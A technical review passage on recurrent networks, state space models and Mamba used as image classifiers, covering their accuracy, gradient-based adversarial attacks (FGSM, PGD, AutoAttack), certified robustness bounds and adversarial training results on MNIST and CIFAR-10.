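| Vanilla network (Qin and Vucinic) | rows | 128 | 21,386 | about 98% |
| LSTM (Qin and Vucinic) | rows | 128 | 81,674 | about 98.7% |
| IRNN (Le and colleagues) | pixels | 100 | about 11,000 | 97% |
| LSTM (Le and colleagues) | pixels | 100 | about 42,000 | 66% |

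The 66% probably reflects poor training rather than a limit of the LSTM. Le and colleagues had tuned it only lightly, and an LSTM reached 98.2% on the same task in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). That paper's unitary network, which multiplies its state by a length-preserving matrix so that information from earlier pixels does not fade, reached only 95.1% in pixel order. With permuted pixels, it outperformed the LSTM by 91.4% to 88%, with less than a quarter of the parameters. The permutation removes the local structure that the LSTM had relied on and leaves mostly long-range dependencies.

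Later network designs were about as accurate when given an image pixel by pixel as when given it row by row. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained several such designs with 128 hidden units, using ten random seeds for each. The designs' average accuracies on pixel-by-pixel input ranged from 96.7% to 99.2%.

Some methods build the sequence from pen strokes or partial views of the image instead of rearranging its pixels. Qin and Vucinic also trained an LSTM on pen strokes, using 50 steps of two coordinates traced from each digit, and got 96% accuracy. An attacker who changes pixels would have to affect the tracing as well. Liu and colleagues move a small window over the image along a set path, and a convolutional network processes each view and passes the result to an LSTM. On MNIST, this reached 94.56% accuracy using at most 69% of the image, whereas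 the same kind of convolutional network reached 99.33% on the whole image.

### Why recurrent networks stayed rare in image classification

A convolutional layer can compute its output at every position at once, but a recurrent network cannot start step 500 until it has finished step 499. It also has to learn which steps are neighbours in the image, while a convolutional filter covers a neighbourhood by design. Recurrent networks had no clear advantage in accuracy to make up for these drawbacks.

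*ReNet* (Visin, Kastner and colleagues, 2015), the best-known attempt, replaces each convolutional layer with four recurrent networks. For MNIST, the first layer cuts the digit into a 14×14 grid of 2×2 patches. One network reads each column downwards and another reads it upwards. The layer joins their states at each position, and two more networks read the result along each row, one in each direction. Each output then depends on the whole image, and opposite corners are 26 steps apart, compared with 783 when a network reads one pixel at a time. Columns do not depend on one another, and neither do rows, so the layer can process each set in parallel.

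ReNet's test errors were 0.45% on MNIST, 12.35% on CIFAR-10 and 2.38% on photographs of house numbers. The best convolutional networks in the comparison had errors of 0.28%, 4.5% and 1.92%. Visin and colleagues had not searched widely for good settings, so ReNet might have done better with more tuning. But it was already large, as its stated layer sizes imply at least 51 million weights in the first fully connected layer of the MNIST version, over 600 times as many as in the whole row-reading LSTM.

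### State space models

State space models remove much of the speed problem by making the recurrence linear. *VCMamba* (2025) gives the continuous system they start from, in which the state changes at the rate Ah + Bx. A step size Δ turns this into a recurrence. In the version that *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) describes, Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = ΔB:

h(t) = Āh(t−1) + B̄x(t)

y(t) = Ch(t)

There is no tanh between steps, so the output is a weighted sum of past inputs:

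y(t) = CB̄x(t) + CĀB̄x(t−1) + CĀ²B̄x(t−2) + …

The recurrence is equivalent to a convolution along the sequence with the fixed filter (CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄, …). Suppose Ā = 0.5, B̄ = C = 1 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 2. The recurrence gives states of 1, 0.5 and 2.25. The filter is (1, 0.5, 0.25), and applying it at the third step also gives 2 + 0 + 0.25 = 2.25. A computer can evaluate the convolution at all positions at once, as S4 does. The network's nonlinearity comes from functions between the layers.

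With a fixed filter, the weight of a past input depends only on how long ago it arrived. *Mamba* (2023) shows this limitation with a copying task. A fixed filter can solve the task when the items to copy come at regular intervals, but if the intervals are random, the model has to select what to remember based on content. Mamba therefore computes B, C and Δ from the input at each step. *Visual Mamba* (2024), a survey, describes B and C as linear functions of the input and Δ as the output of a function that keeps it positive.

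Δ then works much like a gate. If A = −1, a step with Δ = 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds 0.1Bx(t), while a step with Δ = 3 keeps 5% and adds 3Bx(t). There is no longer a fixed filter, but the state update is still linear, so two successive steps combine into one step of the same form. Mamba can still process long sequences in parallel by merging steps this way.

### Scanning in several directions

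In a one-way scan of patches, early patches receive no information from later ones, and vertical neighbours are 14 steps apart. Vim, the network from *Vision Mamba* (2024), scans the patches both forwards and backwards, so early patches also receive information from later ones. *VMamba* (2024) scans along four routes and merges the results. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) lists the routes as top to bottom, bottom to top, left to right and right to left, so vertical neighbours are adjacent in two of the four. VMamba also lowers the image resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do, and some researchers class it as a hybrid of convolution and Mamba. Its robustness may therefore not be typical of state space models.

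Other networks change the scan path. According to VCMamba, PlainMamba's scans always move to an adjacent patch instead of jumping back to the far side at the end of each row. *2DMamba* (2024) scans along the rows and then down the columns, much as ReNet combined two directions. The first patch's contribution then reaches the last patch after 4 multiplications by Ā instead of 8 on a 3×3 grid, and after 26 instead of 195 on a 14×14 grid. If Ā = 0.98 throughout, 59% of that contribution remains after 26 multiplications, but only 2% remains after 195.

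*Partial Ring Scan* (2026) notes that rotating an image also changes which patches are adjacent in the sequence when the scan path is fixed. After a quarter turn, for example, patches that were one step apart in a row-by-row scan are 14 steps apart.

### Patches in a transformer and in Mamba

A vision transformer takes the same 196 patch tokens but carries no state from one to the next. Each layer compares each patch with all 196, which takes 196² = 38,416 comparisons, then converts the results into weights with a softmax and takes a weighted sum. Opposite corners can therefore interact directly, and only the position vectors indicate where each patch belongs. Doubling the photograph's width and height multiplies the number of comparisons by 16, while a state space model needs only four times as many steps.

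Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, put both kinds of network into one formula. Each output is a weighted sum of the tokens, yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, and the networks differ in how they compute the weights. In a transformer, Mᵢⱼ comes from comparing patches i and j. In Mamba, it is

Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ Āᵢ Āᵢ₋₁ … Āⱼ₊₁ B̄ⱼ

for every j up to i, and zero for later patches. Every patch between j and i contributes a factor, so intermediate patches can weaken the connection.

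Yang and colleagues also compared the networks after training each one on ImageNet without labels, freezing it, and fitting a linear classifier to its features. The third network in the table uses linear attention, which drops the softmax so that it too can run as a recurrence, but this recurrence has no forgetting mechanism. The last column shows how well the networks label each pixel of a scene after further training.

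| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Scene labelling (mean overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-B) | 85 million | 78.2% | 43.2% |
| Mamba, scanned both ways (DinoVim-B) | 88 million | 78.1% | 38.0% |
| Linear attention (LinearViT-B) | 85 million | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The recurrent network matches the transformer at classifying images at this size, but not at labelling pixels. The smaller Mamba network needed 40 million parameters to reach 76.7%, while a transformer with 21 million reached 77.0%. The paper's main figure for Mamba, 78.5%, comes from a variant with extra tokens and a classifier four times as large.

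Yang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the rank of M, which limits how much distinct information can pass from one stretch of the sequence to a later one. They argue that Mamba's forgetting factors can raise its limit above that of linear attention. But they assume a single factor per step, so the product of the factors from patch j to patch i splits into a part that depends only on i and a part that depends only on j. Such products form a matrix of rank 1, which cannot raise the limit. The limit is 64 for both models at the sizes the paper uses. Mamba's advantage over linear attention must therefore have another cause. One candidate is the forgetting itself, to which *Demystify Mamba in Vision* attributes Mamba's success, according to Yang and colleagues.

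## Attacks on recurrent image classifiers

A recurrent network classifies an image from its final hidden state, so a change to an early row or pixel can affect the classification only through all the later steps. A gradient-based attack has to backpropagate through those steps.

### The gradient through time

The vanilla network has state h(t) = tanh(Uh(t−1) + Wx(t) + b) and scores Vh(T) + a. The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so the diagonal matrix D(t) with entries 1 − h(t)² contains the derivatives at step t. Multiplying a small change in the input x(t) by D(t)W gives the resulting change in the state h(t), and multiplying that by D(t+1)U gives the change in the next state. The matrix D(t+1)U is the Jacobian of step t+1, which contains the rate at which each entry of the new state changes with each entry of the old one.

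At the output, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is p − e. Here p is the list of class probabilities, and e is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The chain rule multiplies all these pieces together:

gradient for x(t) = (p − e)ᵀV · D(T)U · D(T−1)U ⋯ D(t+1)U · D(t)W

The last input has no Jacobians between it and the final state. The first of 28 rows has 27, and the first of 784 pixels has 783. The entries of D never exceed 1, so tanh can only shrink the signal, while U can shrink or enlarge it. If every Jacobian multiplied the signal by the same factor, the first input would keep the following share:

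| Factor per step | First of 28 rows | First of 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.2% | about 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| 0.9 | 5.8% | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 13 times its size | about 10³² times its size |

In an LSTM, the direct path through the memory cell multiplies the signal by the forget gate at each step, so a gate close to 1 preserves both the gradient and the memory.

### Robustness or masking

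At a factor of 0.85, 32-bit arithmetic stores the gradient as zero for roughly the first 140 pixels, which are the top five rows of the digit image. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD do not change those rows.

If the recurrence really does shrink every signal this way, the attacker loses nothing, because the network ignores those pixels.

A network that retains only 0.9 of its signal at each step would be a poor classifier and probably easy to attack. Less than 0.001% of a digit's signal would survive the 112 steps needed to read the four blank rows at the bottom of the image. An attacker could perturb those rows, where the added signal would have less time to fade. Networks that read MNIST pixel by pixel with 97% to 99% accuracy must carry information across hundreds of steps, so uniform fading cannot describe them well.

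The gradient can also vanish when an early input strongly affects the final state, a problem called gradient masking. For example, in a network with a single hidden unit and U = 3, W = 1 and b = 0, a first input of 0.1 followed by zeros gives states of 0.10, 0.29, 0.70 and 0.97, after which the state settles near 0.995. If the first input is −0.1, the state settles near −0.995, so changing one input by 0.2 reverses the final state, however long the sequence. But tanh is almost flat where its output is near ±0.995, so each later step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03. The gradient for the first input is about 10⁻³⁶ after 28 steps, and after 40 steps 32-bit arithmetic stores it as zero.

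An attacker can tell the two cases apart by making a large change to the early pixels and checking whether the scores change. Computing the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic, which can store numbers down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, often recovers the missing signs. A black-box attack such as Square does not use the gradient.

Lim and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows the same tension between memory and robustness. For a correctly classified image, their lower bound on the L2 minimum perturbation is a fraction. The numerator is proportional to the gap between the probability of the correct class and that of its closest rival. The denominator adds up, over all steps, the largest possible size of the product of Jacobians from that step to the end. With equal step sizes, the sum over 784 steps is 784 if every product has size 1, but about 10 if each step multiplies the size by 0.9. For the same probability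 gap, the guarantee is therefore about 78 times as large for the second network, which retains less of its earlier inputs. Lim and colleagues warn that shrinking the Jacobians can also make gradients vanish in training and limit what the network learns.

### Unrolling the network

A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, and the chain rule does not apply directly to such a loop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the loop by unrolling the network, a technique already common in training. They made one copy of the recurrent cell for each step and connected the copies in a chain. A network that reads 784 pixels one at a time becomes a 784-layer network whose layers share weights. FGSM then works as it does on any other network, if the loss is differentiable and the inputs can take continuous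 values.

Papernot and colleagues tested their method on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Because words are discrete, whereas pixel values are nearly continuous, they searched the dictionary for the replacement for each word that best matched the signs of the gradient. Changing an average of 9 out of 71 words per review made the network misclassify all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews. The experiment showed that unrolling a recurrent network makes it possible to attack it this way, but the number of words changed can't be compared with perturbation sizes in images.

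### Perturbing one row at a time

Unrolling the network requires the whole sequence before the attack can start. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted an attack that could alter a live signal such as speech. Their attack computes the change to each input from that input and the current hidden states, without using later inputs.

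The attacker runs the network on the original and the perturbed sequence side by side, which gives two states, h₁ and h₂. A function V measures how far the perturbed state has moved from where it should be. One choice is half the squared distance between the two states. At each step, the attacker moves every input value by α in the direction that increases V:

d(k) = α · sign(Bᵀ∇V)

Here B is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the current input, and ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the perturbed state. When V is the squared distance, ∇V is h₂ − h₁, so the attack pushes the states further apart along the direction in which they already differ. Deka and colleagues also describe two variants that account for how the perturbation changes B. All three attacks take time proportional to the sequence length.

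They tested the approach on a vanilla network with 56 hidden units that reads MNIST digits in 28 rows. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images fell as follows:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | – |
| 0.05 | 61.34% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% | 89% |

The success rates are calculated assuming that the 4% of images misclassified without attack stay misclassified under it. Linear interpolation between the results at 0.05 and 0.1 gives 50% success at a change of about 0.07, or 18 pixel levels. This is an upper estimate of the median minimum perturbation for correctly classified digits.

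The true median could be much lower, because the attack is greedy and picks the best change for the current row without considering how later rows will interact with it. The success rate also levels off just below 90%, when it should keep rising towards 100%. This may be because large perturbations push all the states into one region, where the network gives every image the same answer and is right for about a tenth of the digits. An attack that steered each digit away from its own class would do better. It is also unclear which of the three variants produced the MNIST results.

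Deka and colleagues prove that the two states keep moving apart if the recurrence separates nearby states everywhere. A tanh network cannot meet this condition everywhere, because tanh flattens near −1 and 1 and draws nearby states together there. The evidence for the attack on MNIST is therefore experimental.

### Five recurrent designs that read one pixel at a time

Lim and colleagues also attacked their networks that read MNIST one pixel at a time. The accuracies are again averages over ten training runs.

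The designs differ mainly in how they preserve a signal over many steps. The exponential RNN uses an orthogonal recurrent matrix, which preserves the length of the state it multiplies. The antisymmetric RNN uses a matrix chosen so that the state neither grows nor fades quickly. The coRNN models its units as coupled oscillators, and the Lipschitz RNN adds a linear term to the usual tanh update. The noisy RNN is a Lipschitz RNN with random noise added to its hidden states during training but not during testing.

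The attack was FGSM. The last column gives the estimated perturbation size at which accuracy falls to half its level on unaltered images, based on linear interpolation between the measured points.

| Network | Unaltered | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Size for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5% | 79.4% | 24.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 0.03 |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7% | 94.5% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 14.3% | 0.06 |
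| coRNN | 99.1% | 97.5% | 85.5% | 55.9% | 35.1% | 0.12 |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 37.1% | 0.12 |
| Noisy RNN, less noise | 99.1% | 98.8% | 94.3% | 79.6% | 58.3% | above 0.15 |
| Noisy RNN, more noise | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 86.8% | 70.6% | above 0.15 |

These sizes are probably FGSM's usual change per pixel, although the paper's notation would make them L2 lengths. An L2 length of 0.1 spread over 784 pixels would change each pixel by less than one level.

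Among the four designs trained without noise, the perturbation size needed for 50% attack success varies by a factor of four, although all four read the same pixels in the same order and have states of the same size. Recurrent classifiers evidently have no typical level of robustness. At a perturbation size of 0.15, the noisy and Lipschitz RNNs differ in accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. They have the same architecture, so this difference comes from training.

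One FGSM step is a weak attack, and the paper's noise tests suggest that the attack missed smaller perturbations that would also have worked. Random noise halved the accuracy of the four designs at a standard deviation only two to four times the FGSM size in the last column. If all 784 pixels had gradients of similar magnitude, noise would need to be about √784 = 28 times as large as an adversarial perturbation to have a similar effect.

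Two things could explain such a small ratio. The gradient might be concentrated in a few pixels, equivalent to 4 to 14 equally influential ones, which seems few for networks this accurate. Or the loss might curve so much along the FGSM step that the attack is much less effective than the gradient predicts. In that case, PGD would find smaller perturbations, and the accuracies in the table are too high by an unknown amount. Lim and colleagues report no iterative attack that could distinguish between these explanations.

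The advantage of the noisy RNN over the Lipschitz RNN is at least partly real, because it also appears in a test that uses no gradients. Under random noise of standard deviation 0.3, the noisy RNN trained with more noise kept 73.5% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for the Lipschitz RNN. Lim and colleagues show that small amounts of noise in the hidden states act, on average, like a penalty on large Jacobians. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain under a stronger attack.

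Pixel order also affects accuracy under noise, but the direction of the effect depends on the design. At a noise level of 0.2, the antisymmetric RNN's accuracy was 22.3% with pixels in their normal order and 89.5% with a fixed random permutation. The same permutation lowered the coRNN's accuracy from 61.9% to 38.25%. Permuting the pixels does not change the size of any perturbation, so these differences come from how the trained networks process the sequence. Lim and colleagues tested the permuted order only with random noise, so it is unknown whether pixel order would have the same effects under attack.

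### Certified lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size does so.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, developed what they believe was the first method to certify recurrent networks in this way. For a vanilla network, it works as follows:

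1. Pick a size ε and work out the range of values that can enter each hidden unit when every input changes by at most ε.
2. Within that range, replace tanh by two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it.
3. Substitute these lines backwards from the last step to the first. Each class score then lies between two linear functions of the pixels, whose extreme values have a simple formula.
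4. Certify ε if the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class.

A binary search finds the largest ε that passes.

The lines introduce some slack. If a unit's input can range from 0 to 1, for example, tanh lies above the line 0.76z and below the line 0.07 + 0.79z. These lines are up to 0.09 apart, so the method includes states that the network can never reach. This widens the ranges at the next step, so the slack grows with the length of the sequence.

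An LSTM is harder to certify because its gates multiply other quantities that also depend on the input. Ko and colleagues bound each of these products with a pair of planes instead of lines. They derive similar bounds for the GRU but test only vanilla networks and LSTMs.

The networks read MNIST digits divided into 4, 7 or 14 frames, one frame per step. For comparison, each network was attacked with an adapted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives average L∞ bounds for the sizes tested in both designs.

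| Frames | Hidden units | Vanilla, certified | Vanilla, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.019 | 0.256 | 0.020 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.022 | 0.296 | 0.022 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.024 | 0.354 | 0.022 | 0.330 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.013 | 0.242 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.008 | 0.289 | 0.010 | 0.315 |

Across all twelve networks in the study, the attack needed perturbations 13 to 38 times as large as the certified size. The range of possible true averages is nearly the same for a vanilla network and the matching LSTM, so the results do not show which design is harder to attack.

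The upper bounds are probably loose. They average between 0.24 and 0.35, whereas Deka and colleagues fooled their vanilla network on half of the correctly classified digits with changes of about 0.07. The comparison is inexact because the networks differ and the 0.07 is a median rather than a mean, but Ko and colleagues also say that their version of the attack puts more weight on succeeding than on keeping the perturbation small.

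The lower bounds are loose too, especially for longer sequences. Ko and colleagues report that both bounds generally fall as the number of frames grows. Their bounds apply to each frame separately, so this fall does not by itself show that longer sequences make a network easier to attack. Changes with an L2 norm of ε in each of m frames have a combined L2 norm of ε√m over the whole image. This conversion is applied in the table for the vanilla networks with 32 hidden units.

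| Frames | Attack, per frame | Attack, whole image | Certified, per frame | Certified, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.38 | 2.75 | 0.203 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 2.73 | 0.105 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.76 | 2.84 | 0.049 | 0.18 |

The whole-image attack size is an upper limit, because it assumes every frame changes as much as the most changed one. It barely changes as the sequence gets longer, while the certified size falls by more than half. The simplest explanation is that the certificate becomes looser with each step, not that the network becomes easier to attack.

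Ko and colleagues also report a third estimate, calculated by dividing the margin by the largest gradients found near the image. Its L∞ averages are between 0.08 and 0.14, closer to the result from Deka and colleagues, but it is not guaranteed. For the vanilla network with 14 frames and 64 hidden units, the estimated average L1 minimum is 2.60 per frame, although the attack succeeded with an average of 2.11.

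The method can also certify one step at a time, with all the other inputs fixed. Ko and colleagues did this for an LSTM that reads digits as pen movements. The later points tended to have larger certified bounds, so the network tolerated more change near the end of the sequence. One would expect the reverse if the only factor were the network's fading memory. They point out that each input records the movement from the previous point, so changing an early input shifts the rest of the digit.

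Certification is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 images took about four hours for an LSTM with 4 frames and a day for one with 14. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes ARC, a later method that certifies recurrent networks against changes to text and saves computation by reusing hidden states when sentences begin with the same words. Hidden states can be reused less often for pixel perturbations, because a pixel has many more possible values than a word has plausible substitutes.

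### Software testing of LSTMs

In software engineering, coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has exercised. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, applied this idea to the inside of an LSTM. Their tool records, for example, at which steps the hidden state changes sharply or the forget gate lets a lot through. To generate test images, it starts from training images and takes a random number of gradient steps of random size, then discards any result too far from the original in L2 distance.

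Huang and colleagues tried a test-generation tool on an LSTM that reads each MNIST image as a sequence of 28 rows and classifies 98.7% of test images correctly. They generated 2,000 test images with the tool and plotted how many were adversarial as the permitted L2 distance grew. They suggest comparing networks by the area under this curve, but they tested only one image classifier.

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) reports results for the same tool on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. In under ten minutes, the tool generated 10,000 images, of which 1,606 (16%) were adversarial, but only 51 of those were unique. The 16% is a share of generated images rather than originals, so it is not an attack success rate.

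In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) search for inputs that make an LSTM's states inconsistent. Normally, a larger previous state and a larger memory cell lead to a larger new state. Their attack follows the gradient towards inputs that raise the previous state and memory cell while lowering the new state. They report finding adversarial inputs at a rate 52.65% to 66.45% higher than testRNN on an MNIST LSTM.

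Neuron coverage is a poor guide to robustness. Guo and colleagues covered all of a language model's neurons with at most four inputs, and found no adversarial input among them.

### Recurrent and convolutional networks compared

There is little evidence on whether recurrent networks are easier or harder to attack than convolutional networks. None of these experiments includes a convolutional network, and the available figures for such networks come from separate studies with different training and attacks.

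Huang et al. (2019), in *Revisit Lmser and its further development based on convolutional layers*, trained a convolutional network on MNIST and attacked it with FGSM at a perturbation size of 0.3. Its accuracy fell from 99.48% to 5.2%, while that of a fully connected network fell from over 98% to 2.68%. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a convolutional network kept 73.88% accuracy under FGSM at 0.1. The table lists these figures alongside those for recurrent networks.

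| Network | Attack | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*) | FGSM | 73.88% | – |
| Convolutional (Huang et al.) | FGSM | – | 5.2% |
| Vanilla, 28 rows (Deka and colleagues) | step by step | 29.76% | 10.29% |
| Four designs, 784 pixels (Lim and colleagues) | FGSM | 11.4% to 58.9% | – |
| Noisy RNNs, 784 pixels (Lim and colleagues) | FGSM | 79.6% to 86.8% | – |

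At a perturbation size of 0.1, the convolutional network did better than every recurrent network trained without noise. At 0.3, a different convolutional network did worse than the vanilla recurrent network. Neither result supports a general ranking of convolutional and recurrent networks, because FGSM's strength depends on how much a network's loss curves along the step, and the step-by-step attack seems to become less effective at large perturbation sizes. At 0.1, the four recurrent designs trained without noise span 47 points, much more than the 15 points between the best of them and the convolutional network.

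Testing a recurrent network with perturbations computed on a convolutional one would not fill the gap, because the recurrent network could resist those perturbations and still be vulnerable to ones computed on itself. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, a convolutional network kept more than 90% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.1 in all attacks that used perturbations computed on another network, even when the two networks differed only in their activation function.

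A proper comparison on MNIST would take little compute, because an LSTM that reads each image row by row has about 82,000 parameters and a convolutional network of the same size is easy to train. Running PGD on the unrolled LSTM in 64-bit arithmetic, with many steps and restarts, would avoid most of the numerical problems with the LSTM's gradients, and the Square attack would help to detect saturated states. CIFAR-10 would be a more informative test, because all the image experiments on recurrent networks described here used handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing.

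## Attacks on state space models

A state space model updates its state by a linear rule, h(t) = Āh(t−1) + B̄x(t), and its output is y(t) = Ch(t), so one can calculate the exact effect of a perturbation on a single layer.

### How an input error travels through the recurrence

Suppose an attacker adds δ(t) to each input x(t). Running the layer on both versions of the image and subtracting one state from the other cancels the original inputs. The difference e(t) then follows the same rule as the state:

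e(t) = Āe(t−1) + B̄δ(t)

The change in the output is

CB̄δ(t) + CĀB̄δ(t−1) + CĀ²B̄δ(t−2) + …

In a state space model with fixed parameters, such as S4, a single layer applies the same filter to a given perturbation whatever the image, so the perturbation always changes the layer's output in the same way.

In a state space model whose state is a single number, with Ā = 0.9 and B̄ = C = 1, changing one pixel by 0.03 changes the output by 0.03 at that step, by 0.027 at the next, and by only 0.002 after 27 more steps. If every pixel rises by 0.03, the effects add up, and the output change approaches 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by 0.07. At Ā = 0.99, the output change approaches 3 for the aligned perturbation and 0.21 for the random one. The longer memory therefore raises the ratio of the aligned effect to the random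 effect from about 4 to 14.

However, the image accumulates in the same way as the perturbation. A long run of pixels with the value 0.5 builds up to an output of 5 when Ā = 0.9. Accumulation therefore makes a network easy to attack only if the filter amplifies the perturbation more than it amplifies the features that separate the classes.

*A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives a bound for vector states. If each step multiplies the length of any state difference by at most ρ < 1, and B̄ multiplies the length of any input by at most b, then an input change of length ε at step s changes the state at step t by at most bερ^(t−s). Summed over all steps, this is at most bε/(1 − ρ).

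### When the input sets the parameters

In Mamba, B, C and Δ depend on the input, so a perturbation also changes how the layer uses the state stored from earlier inputs. Suppose A = −1, B = 1, the old state is 2, the input is 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. The new state is 0.905 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.860. Raising the input to 0.53 adds 0.003 if Δ stays the same. If the change also raises Δ to 0.12, the new state is 1.837, a drop of 0.022. The effect through Δ is larger because Δ rescales the whole stored state.

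In the notation of Yang and colleagues, who write the layer as a matrix M multiplying the inputs, the perturbation turns M into M′, and the output changes by

M′δ + (M′ − M)x

With fixed parameters the second term is zero. In Mamba it depends on the image, and it need not be proportional to the perturbation.

### The error bounds of Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues derive a lower and an upper bound on the output error, which they define as the expected squared length of the output change over all L steps. For fixed parameters the bounds are

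μ²c₁ Σ |λmin|^(j−1) (CB̄)² ≤ expected error ≤ c₂M Σ |λmax|^(j−1) (CB̄)²

where j runs from 1 to L. The numbers λmin and λmax are the eigenvalues of Ā (the factors by which it multiplies the directions it leaves unturned) with the smallest and largest absolute values. The theorem assumes a single input channel and treats the perturbation as random, with the same mean μ at every step and a mean square of at most M. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive.

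They conclude that fixed-parameter models have an error floor that rises with sequence length, so adversarial training can do little to reduce the error. This does not follow, because the floor is proportional to μ², and the mean μ is near zero for a perturbation that raises and lowers pixels equally often. Training also changes Ā, B̄ and C, so it can move the floor. The upper bound is extremely loose, because the proof defines c₂ as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends only on the sequence length L, and this eigenvalue is about 425,000 for 1,024 steps.

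The upper bound is also wrong for some states with more than one number. Suppose a state has two numbers, which Ā multiplies by 0.9 and 0.5, with B̄ = (1, −1) and C = (1, 1). Then CB̄ = 0, so the theorem limits the error to zero, but a change to one input alters the next output by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 times the size of that change. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment also have more than one state number per channel; they have 64.

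Qi and colleagues argue that the error can explode in Mamba. They use the exact form of the discretised input matrix, B̄ = (Ā − I)(ΔA)⁻¹ΔB, where I is the identity matrix. Δ depends on the input and may come close to zero, which makes (ΔA)⁻¹ grow without limit, and they conclude that B̄ does too. But Ā − I shrinks at the same rate and offsets this growth. With A = −1 and B = 1, B̄ equals 1 − exp(−Δ), which is 0.095 at Δ = 0.1 and 0.001 at Δ = 0.001. A small Δ therefore makes the model ignore an input. The proof of the theorem also applies the same matrix to the original and perturbed images, so it omits the (M′ − M)x term that distinguishes Mamba.

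*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small changes to the state and input of a Mamba block cause deviations that do not grow exponentially over later steps. The result does not rule out a large jump at the step where the attacker changes Δ.

Shrinking a model's internal state does not necessarily improve its output. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) reports that a training penalty reduced the size of Mamba's internal state on corrupted time series in all 35 test conditions, but forecasting errors stayed the same. The paper attributes this to the layers around the Mamba block absorbing much of the disturbance. The corruptions were not adversarial, and the task was not image classification.

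### Five designs that read CIFAR-10 pixel by pixel

Qi and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their theorem. They trained five small networks, each using a different design with four layers of width 128, on CIFAR-10 images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels with three colour values each. S4 is the original design, and DSS simplifies it with a diagonal state matrix. S5 processes all channels in one joint state space model. Mega combines a simple state space model with attention, which transformers use to compare all positions. Only Mamba has state space parameters that depend on the input.

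With an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the five networks given standard training from 70–79% on unaltered images to less than 1%. These figures come from the checkpoints that did best against ten-step PGD. At the final checkpoints, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% for all five.

They also trained the networks on ten-step PGD images and, separately, with TRADES, which trains on unaltered images and penalises any difference between a network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoints.

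| Network | PGD training: unaltered | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES: unaltered | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.67% | 36.19% | 30.90% | 63.91% | 36.00% | 30.55% |
| DSS | 64.92% | 37.31% | 31.65% | 65.08% | 37.44% | 32.55% |
| S5 | 53.93% | 31.49% | 28.89% | 57.68% | 31.34% | 26.56% |
| Mega | 72.54% | 40.53% | 25.79% | 71.01% | 43.65% | 37.50% |
| Mamba | 58.69% | 35.98% | 33.07% | 60.93% | 34.84% | 29.87% |

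None of these networks shows the collapse in accuracy on unaltered images that PGD training caused on MNIST. Their ranking under AutoAttack depends on the training method. Mega moves from last after PGD training to first after TRADES, while Mamba drops from first to fourth.

Which model is most robust also depends on the attack. Qi and colleagues write that Mega has the highest adversarial accuracy after adversarial training, against both PGD and AutoAttack. After PGD training, however, Mega leads only against ten-step PGD, which overstates its robust accuracy by at least 14.7 points, compared with 2.6 to 5.7 points for the other models. They also conclude that input-dependent parameters do not help. The TRADES results fit that conclusion, but after PGD training Mamba has the highest robust accuracy of the five models under AutoAttack and the lowest attack success rate, at 44% compared with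 64% for Mega.

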